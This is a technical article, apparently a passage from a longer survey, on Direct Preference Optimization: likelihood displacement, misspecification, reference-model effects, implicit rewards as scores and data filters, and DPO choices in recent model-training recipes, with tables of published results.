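| Policy | A | B | C | Odds of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Optimum, penalty on all answers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.04 |
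| Optimum, penalty on A and B only | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 2.04 |

The two optimal policies have the same DPO loss, but in the last row the chosen answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. Under the restricted penalty, every answer in the data ends up with at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. The loss therefore permits displacement, but whether it happens depends on how training updates the network.

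Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the starting model 51.8% of the time after one epoch, but only 34.7% of the time after four.

SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, in effect raises beta for a response as its probability falls. It cut the share of continual decliners to 4.21% and kept the win rate near 51% throughout. After one epoch, however, it was no better than DPO.

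### Similar answers share parameters

A softmax layer turns the tokens' raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If every logit were a separate parameter, a DPO step on two single-token answers would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. The chosen token would always gain probability, so displacement in this simplest case comes from parameters that the tokens share.

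In a language model, each logit is the inner product of two vectors: W_z, which belongs to token z, and a hidden embedding h, which represents the text so far. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. Through this movement, the logit of every token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

Suppose one coordinate of these vectors is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and the other coordinates relevant to the step are equal. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference in that coordinate is −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2.

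| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have increased by a factor of e, but the most likely answer is now the opposite of the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. These are averages over ten runs, with the chosen token's probability at its lowest point during training:

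| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement is harmless when the probability goes to another spelling of the same word, but harmful when it goes to the opposite answer, which happened when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings.

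For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. They trained separately on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the score's range. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and at the lowest scores they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive.

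Another mechanism operates after the two answers diverge, where the rejected tokens follow contexts that the chosen answer doesn't share, so no chosen token offsets the update. If each logit can be adjusted separately, a step against a rejected token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose the rejected token is already almost impossible and the others have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A step of size 1 changes these to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, so only the most likely token gains probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) counters it by weakening the update against responses that are already very unlikely.

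### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The labels favored refusals over compliant answers, and a reward model ranked the two responses when both refused or both complied. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

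On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. A label that ranks two refusals doesn't indicate whether refusing is better than complying, but the updates still made compliance more likely.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses did. Training only on pairs of compliant answers also lowered refusal rates, so the problem was not limited to pairs of refusals.

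### When losing probability is correct

A chosen response can be better than the rejected one and still worse than most of what the model could write. Under QRPO's rewards with a beta of 0.1, for example, only the top 23% of the reference model's answers should gain probability. If a judge picks the better of two random samples, both fall below that threshold in 0.77² = 59% of cases, and the optimal policy then makes even the chosen one less likely. A fall in the average probability of chosen responses is therefore not enough to show that training has gone wrong.

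The probability taken from a pair is also tiny, since a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The effect on the model's outputs therefore depends on which other answers change in probability along with the pair.

In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair. The combined probability fell under DPO, and they correctly infer that probability moved to responses outside the data. Those responses already had nearly all the probability before training.

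The paper introducing BDPO points out that DPO's loss can approach zero if the rejected response's probability does, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. BDPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's, which limits how much the loss can fall by suppressing that response alone. On IFEval, BDPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a seven-billion-parameter model. These scores come from single runs.

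### Keeping the pair's total constant

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to a lack of normalization. In its account of the example, training lowers the likelihoods of both A and B but leaves C's unchanged. Suppose the likelihoods become 0.06 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.30 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. B has fallen from 0.30 to 0.25 even though it is the preferred answer, and C, which no label covers, has gained. If the total for A and B stayed at 0.70, B could rise to 0.45 and A fall to 0.25 without affecting C.

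The paper therefore adds a penalty to the length-normalized DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{R}=\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Adding this penalty to DPO gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO. *C2-DPO* (2025) had earlier constrained the pair's probabilities in a similar way.

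The explanation treats two different normalizers as one. A softmax policy's probabilities sum to 1 after every training step, as the paper acknowledges, so they never sum to 0.48. The Z(x) in DPO's derivation depends on the unknown true reward, and training cannot change it. Displacement therefore can't be a failure of normalization. It can happen because the loss has no term for how the policy divides probability between the pair and all other responses.

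The missing term also does not cause displacement by itself. If A, B and C had separate logits, a DPO step that lowered A's logit by 0.5 and raised B's by 0.5 would give probabilities of 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. The chosen answer, B, would become more likely and C's probability would barely change, even without a penalty. The result in the paper's example also requires something else, such as shared parameters.

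The penalty is better understood as an assumption that the pair's total probability should stay the same. This assumption is wrong in the example with rewards, where the optimal policy lowers the total from 0.70 to 0.60 because C is better than A. It is a reasonable guess for answers sampled from the reference model, since the average of π*/π_ref over such answers is exactly 1. But this argument applies to ordinary probabilities, and the penalty uses length-normalized ones.

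### What N-DPO and N-SimPO changed

The paper tested both methods on three models trained on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points from the starting model on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.80 | 21.7%, −3.25 | 9.0%, −1.58 |
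| N-DPO | 25.5%, −0.98 | 25.0%, +3.04 | 9.9%, +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.27 | 26.7%, +1.14 | 5.2%, −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1%, −3.41 | 25.5%, +3.69 | 8.7%, −4.81 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures with all three models, while the results for N-SimPO were mixed. The abstract reports a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, but the gain calculated from these win rates is 15%.

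Besides adding the penalty, N-DPO differs from DPO in averaging over tokens and in its tuned learning rate, which is about three times as high. In an ablation, removing only the penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. The penalty seems to help a little, although N-DPO's scores in this ablation differ from those in the main comparison by up to 4.4 points.

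N-DPO's implicit reward also ranked the chosen response first more often than DPO's in five of six tests on Llama and OLMo. These tests compare answers to the same prompt. The penalty doesn't put scores from different prompts on a common scale, because it ties each response's score to the other response in its pair.

The paper's finding on outlier tokens is more informative about displacement. With DPO on Llama, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10. A single token at −10 makes the response about 22,000 times less likely. Token counts in the appendix imply that outliers account for about two thirds of the net decline in log-probability on both Mistral and OLMo, although they make up 4.9% of the tokens on Mistral and 1.8% on OLMo. Many outliers are word fragments, line breaks or common words such as "the". This may explain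 how a model can write better answers while its training responses become much less likely.

On Llama, N-DPO moved the lowest log-ratios closer to zero. On the other two models, the average log-ratio per token was lower with N-DPO than with DPO (−0.48 compared with −0.30 on Mistral, and −0.38 compared with −0.16 on OLMo). On Mistral, the outliers also became more extreme. The higher learning rate may be responsible. N-DPO still scored better on both models, so its benefits do not depend on reducing displacement.

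### Policies that cannot represent the reward

Gopalan and colleagues explain poor results within one prompt by the limits of the policy class. They show that with unlimited labels, DPO finds the implicit reward r̂ that minimizes

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

over all implicit rewards the policy can represent. Here p* and p̂ are the preference probabilities under the true and the implicit reward, d_KL measures the mismatch between them, and n counts how often each pair occurs. If the policy can represent the true reward differences, every mismatch is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, and the counts decide which errors it makes.

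In their one-parameter example from earlier, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C and a beta of 1, the counts change the result completely:

| Nearly all comparisons are between | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
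| Best policy under the drift penalty | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the best answer loses probability to a worse one. No unseen answer is involved, so this failure differs from displacement. RLHF with an accurate reward model would reach the last row regardless of the counts.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A second term steers the offsets toward reward changes that, to a first approximation, would not change the RLHF policy. The offsets can then account for what the policy cannot represent. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

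These gains don't establish that misspecification limited DPO's performance. Large models usually have far more parameters than there are training pairs, so they can often fit every observed margin, unlike the policy in the example. Comparing methods on fixed datasets also doesn't test the theory's distinctive prediction, which is that changing how often each kind of pair occurs changes the ranking DPO learns, even if judges' preferences stay the same.

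### Reference models that disfavor the chosen response

Yang and colleagues blame the reference model instead. They predict that when this model gives the rejected response a much higher probability, DPO will improve the odds of the chosen response but stop before it becomes the more likely one, because the gradient weight falls as the margin grows. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability is 47 higher for the rejected response, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

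Their claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum prefers the chosen response in every pair also conflicts with a result from Gopalan and colleagues. If the policy can represent the reward and the labels occur in their true proportions, DPO reaches the RLHF policy whichever response that policy prefers. For example, when the reward gap is 2, judges pick the better response 88% of the time, and the loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 2.

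When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and RLHF to this unlimited margin. But the margin is equally unlimited when the reference model already favors the chosen response, so their condition does not separate the two cases.

They report that 45.5% of the pairs in an UltraFeedback-based dataset violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the measurement compares the probabilities of whole responses, so a good response can fail simply because it is long. The rewards also hardly affect the violation rate, because the average reward gap divided by beta was 0.20. At a beta of 0.1, that means a gap of 0.02, and a Bradley–Terry judge with that gap would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time.

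In a more direct experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO or with their own method, CPO, which adds a margin to the loss that is larger when the reference model gives the two responses low probabilities. The printed formula divides by the probability of each whole response, which would make the margin extremely large for long answers, so an implementation would need to rescale it.

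| Share of data used to corrupt the reference model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

In these runs, many pairs stayed in the predicted region under DPO. Their odds of the chosen response over the rejected one had improved since the start, but the rejected response was still more likely. Most pairs left the region under CPO. With the original reference model, CPO scored only 1.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (26.6% against 25.1%).

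CPO's advantage may come from something other than correcting the order of the responses. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix that treats the reference model as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected response. This removes the negative targets they blame for DPO's failures, but it scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

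## Implicit rewards and length corrections in released models

A DPO-trained model and its reference model can together score any answer to any prompt. Researchers use these scores to rank answers, select training data and rate the steps of mathematical solutions. Every score omits a prompt-dependent constant, beta log Z(x), so whether a use is valid depends on which scores it compares.

| Use of the scores | Does the constant cancel? |
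|---|---|
| Ranking several answers to one prompt | Yes |
| Comparing the gap between two answers to one prompt with the gap at another prompt | Yes, if beta and the reference model stay the same |
| Ranking answers to different prompts, or applying one cutoff to all of them | Only if the prompts have equal values |

In the birthday toast and burn advice example, the good answer scores 2 points higher than the bad one for the toast and 4 points higher for the advice, on both the true and the implicit scale. But a filter that keeps every answer with an implicit reward above 0.6 would keep the sound advice (0.675) and discard the charming toast (0.566), although the toast has the higher true reward.

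### Accuracy against explicit reward models

Benchmarks for reward models compare responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on prompts that each had one verified better response and one worse one. A model is right if it scores the better response higher. Some of the worse responses look polished but answer a different prompt. The prompt-dependent constant still cancels in these cases, because the model scores both responses as answers to the original prompt.

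These are accuracies in percent for three explicit reward models and three models trained with DPO. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling 34B | explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
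| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | DPO | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 |

The DPO models were competitive on chat, somewhat weaker on safety and reasoning, and close to chance on the older test sets, which include Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries. Lambert and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize. The missing constant can't be the cause, because it cancels in every comparison. The explicit models may have trained on data more like those test sets.

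In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking, with DPO models doing better than comparable explicit models on a benchmark designed to separate substance from style. For most of its prompts, the same model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong response, and each response comes in a concise, a detailed and a Markdown version. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, even a leading explicit model, Skywork-Reward, was right only 46.6% of the time.

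Explicit models again do better on the newest of these benchmarks, *RMGAP*. Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. For example, a request for a definition of armed robbery for legal documents calls for a terse, formal response, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a longer, casual one. A reward model therefore has to rank the same four responses differently when the prompt changes, but each ranking is still within one prompt.

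| Scoring model | Right between two responses | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Skywork-Reward V2 Qwen3 8B, explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta, DPO | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral 7B, explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The comparison between the two Tülu models is the fairest in the table because they share a backbone. The explicit version was more accurate in all four subject areas, and its rankings changed less when Zhou and Li paraphrased the prompts. But Zhou and Li scored the DPO version by summing its log-ratios, while Tülu 3's developers had trained it on averaged ones. This mismatch could matter because average response length in the benchmark ranges from 528 tokens for the tersest style to 1,117 for the most verbose. Scoring the same model with averages would show whether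 the mismatch explains some of the gap.

### Typos, translations and longer answers

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how changes to the test data affect 26 reward models. For each pair of responses, they calculated the model's confidence in the better one as the sigmoid of the reward gap. They then altered either the prompt or the responses and measured how far the confidence fell. Changes to the prompt included typing errors, irrelevant usernames and web links. Changes to the responses included synonyms, translation, added length and Markdown.

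A prompt with typos is a different prompt, with its own partition function. Zang and colleagues' comparison is still valid because they first take the gap between two scores under the same prompt, which cancels the partition function term, and then compare the gaps across prompts.

On chat questions from RM-Bench, Tülu 2 13B, trained with DPO, was one of only four models whose confidence did not fall significantly under any of the ten changes. The confidence of SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, another DPO model, fell significantly under all five changes to the responses but none of the changes to the prompts. Markdown had the largest effect, with an average drop of 0.91 standard deviations. Robustness therefore varies widely among DPO models. A small drop doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since its confidence may have been low to begin with.

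### Scoring without the reference model

Developers often release a trained model without the checkpoint that served as its reference. For such cases, both *RM-Bench* and *Reward Auditor* set the reference probability of every response to 1, so the score is the policy's log-probability alone. This removes something that doesn't cancel. If beta is 1, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\log Z(x)+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

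and the last term differs between two responses to the same prompt. In the example of the sky, the optimal policy gives "grey" and "green" the same probability, 0.1, so they tie without the reference model. Their true rewards are 0 and −0.69. The reference model is needed to show that "grey" became half as likely during training and "green" a quarter as likely.

Length makes the problem much worse. In the chat part of RM-Bench, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the wrong responses in Markdown average 489. At a log-probability of −1 per token, they score −40 and −489, a gap too large for any realistic difference in content to offset. Such a score would be right almost every time in the benchmark's hard case, where the correct response is concise and the wrong one is elaborate, and wrong almost every time the styles were reversed. Its average accuracy could look ordinary, but Liu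 and colleagues report the two cases separately, so their results would expose the problem.

A score without a reference model can still be useful if it limits the effect of length. EndoRM, one of the methods in *RMGAP*, adds up the log-probabilities that an ordinary chat model gives to the tokens in a response, with each token weighted 0.93 times as much as the one before. The fiftieth token has about 3% of the first token's weight, so the score depends mostly on how a response begins. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, EndoRM chose correctly between two responses 61.3% of the time, more often than either DPO model. This doesn't show that DPO scores don't need the reference model, because EndoRM also uses a different chat model and weights tokens differently.

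### Choosing training pairs by the reward gap

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) select preference data by comparing implicit reward gaps across prompts. For every pair in a dataset, they subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen response's. They then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them. All the scores come from one policy, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO, and one reference model, its checkpoint before preference training. Each pair's constant therefore cancels, and all the gaps are on the same scale. The value of beta doesn't affect the selection, because a larger one would multiply every gap by the same number and leave their order unchanged. However, combining gaps from two policies with different betas would not be safe.

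Qi and colleagues used the selected pairs to train an explicit reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, which they tested on RewardBench, and to train Tülu 3 8B with DPO, which they tested on AlpacaEval 2. The first three columns of results are accuracies, and the last three are length-controlled win rates.

| Dataset | Reward model, smallest gaps | Random 10% | All data | DPO, smallest gaps | Random 10% | All data |
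|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Selecting by gap beat random selection in all eight comparisons, so the scores carry information across prompts. The paper reports that the selected data beat the full datasets in over 67.5% of cases, but its detailed reward model results show this in only 11 of 20. On reasoning, the full dataset was better every time, by 83.5% to 61.4% on the Skywork data. For DPO training, the selected data beat the full datasets in seven of eight comparisons. On Skywork, selecting the data and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything.

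Qi and colleagues justify the method by arguing that pairs with a gap near zero are hard and therefore most useful for training. However, they rank gaps by their numerical value, with negative ones first. A negative gap means that the selecting model gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward. If this happens for more than a tenth of the pairs, every selected pair is one that the model ranks in the wrong order. DPO models misrank more than a tenth of the pairs on RewardBench, so the method may mostly select pairs on which the model and the labels disagree. Some of these will be hard cases and others labeling errors.

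The method was not very sensitive to the choice of models. Replacing the Llama pair with Tülu 3 before and after DPO lowered the reward model's accuracy on the Skywork data from 75.9% to 75.0%, and using Gemma 2 2B with and without instruction tuning lowered it to 74.9%. The Gemma log-ratio covers all of the model's instruction tuning, so it is not strictly an implicit reward, but it was still useful for selection.

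Dividing each implicit reward by the length of its response reduced accuracy to 74.2%. Long responses tend to have larger summed gaps in either direction, so ranking by these gaps favors long pairs. The chosen responses in the selected pairs averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset. But length explains only part of the benefit, because selecting the longest 10% of pairs gave an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random selection.

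### Rating the steps of a solution

A process reward model rates each step of a solution, which usually requires people or programs to label the steps. Implicit process rewards avoid this. Developers train the log-ratio on labels for complete solutions, right or wrong, and then use beta times the log-ratio of each step's tokens as that step's score. If each label applies to a single solution, with no second solution for comparison, a natural loss is

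$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{right}\\[2pt]-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

This uses zero as the dividing line for every problem. The true reward is the implicit reward plus beta log Z(x), so this amounts to assuming that beta log Z(x) is zero for every problem.

That assumption fails when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a right solution has a reward of 2, a wrong one has a reward of −2 and beta is 1. The reference model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, so log Z(x) is 1.90 for the easy problem and −0.15 for the hard one. The optimal policy then has these implicit rewards:

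| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.10 | −3.90 |
| Hard problem | 2.15 | −1.85 |

A cutoff of zero still separates right solutions from wrong ones, because a problem's value always lies between the two rewards. A cutoff of 1 would reject every right solution to the easy problem. The loss also pushes the scores of right solutions to both problems in the same direction without limit, although the policy can't make right solutions to the easy problem much more likely than they already are.

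Comparing the scores of individual steps across problems is easier to justify. If only the final answer earns a reward, each earlier step's score is the change in the state value. Suppose one insight in the hard problem raises the reference model's chance of success from 10% to 90%. The state value rises from −0.15 to 1.90, so the insight scores 2.05, and the remaining steps of a correct solution add 0.10. Step scores from different problems can therefore be compared as measures of progress. Their sum measures progress from the starting point, so a high total may only mean that the problem was hard. Using the totals to pick the best of several solutions to one problem is safe, because they all start from the same point.

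### What developers put in the loss

Training recipes for released models include several of the changes to DPO discussed so far. The Llama 3 recipe leaves formatting tokens out of the loss. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes average the log-ratios over each response, and the recipe for the Apertus models, from a Swiss open-source project, uses QRPO.

Masking formatting tokens is a mild case of scoring only part of an answer. A marker that opens the model's turn has the same context in both responses, so its log-ratio cancels and masking it doesn't affect the margin. A marker that ends the turn follows different text in each response, so masking it removes a term that reflects how likely the model is to stop there. The effect on the margin is small if training barely changes that probability.

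*Limite 1B*, an October 2026 report on a small mathematical model, describes a DPO stage that averages the log-ratios over each response's tokens to remove the effect of length. The team trained for one epoch, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each and a beta of 5. For two responses of 5,000 tokens, this is equivalent to using a beta of 0.001 with summed log-ratios. The policy and the reference model started from the same checkpoint, and every pair fit within the limit of 65,536 tokens, so no response was cut off.

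The preference pairs came from Olmo 3's mathematical data, with its large and small Qwen 3 models as the two sources. The team tested the model before and after DPO with two limits on the length of its context. These are the percentages of problems it solved:

| Benchmark | Before DPO, 64k tokens | After DPO, 64k tokens | Before DPO, 128k tokens | After DPO, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
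| AIME 2026 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 91.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 74.2 |
| APEX Shortlist | 23.3 | 21.8 | 25.3 | 34.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

DPO improved all seven scores with the longer limit but lowered four of them with the shorter one. Doubling the limit raised the scores by an average of 1.6 points before DPO and 9.7 points after it. The most likely explanation is that DPO made the model's solutions much longer, even though the loss averaged over tokens, so many of them were cut off at the shorter limit. This would fit the evidence that a model can learn to write at length from other features of the chosen responses.

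The team also changed how many requests the model handled at once between the two limits, which might have affected the scores. But they made the same change after the next stage of training, reinforcement learning with a limit of about 65,000 tokens. There the longer limit added only 0.7 points on average, apparently because the model had learned to finish within the shorter limit. Comparing response lengths before and after DPO would resolve the question.

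For reinforcement learning, the same team instead divided the loss by the total number of tokens in a batch, which gives long solutions more influence than averaging within each solution would. They write that "both choices introduce length-dependent biases" and that they preferred the token-level one. They also had to supply the constant that DPO cancels. In the first two runs, they subtracted the average reward of several solutions to the same problem, which estimates the problem's value under the current policy. In the last run, a separate network estimated the value after every token.

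### What adoption can show

The gains of *Limite 1B* with the longer limit show that length-normalized DPO can work on very long solutions. They don't show that it works better than summed log-ratios, because they are measured against the model before DPO. The same caution applies whenever developers report only the version they chose. A final model also reflects its starting checkpoint, its data and every later stage of training. Lambert considers the choice among DPO and related methods far less important than the initial model and the data.

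Training recipes that share a component are not always separate evidence for it. *Limite 1B* took its preference pairs from Olmo 3, so any feature of those pairs that makes averaging useful or useless would affect both models. Independent choices are stronger evidence. For example, according to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently chose the same pairing of Qwen 3 models.

A successful recipe is even weaker evidence for its developers' explanation of why it works. Around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024, the accepted view was that some responses in preference data had to come from the model being trained. A year later, the recipes for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 supported a different theory, that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than which models wrote them.
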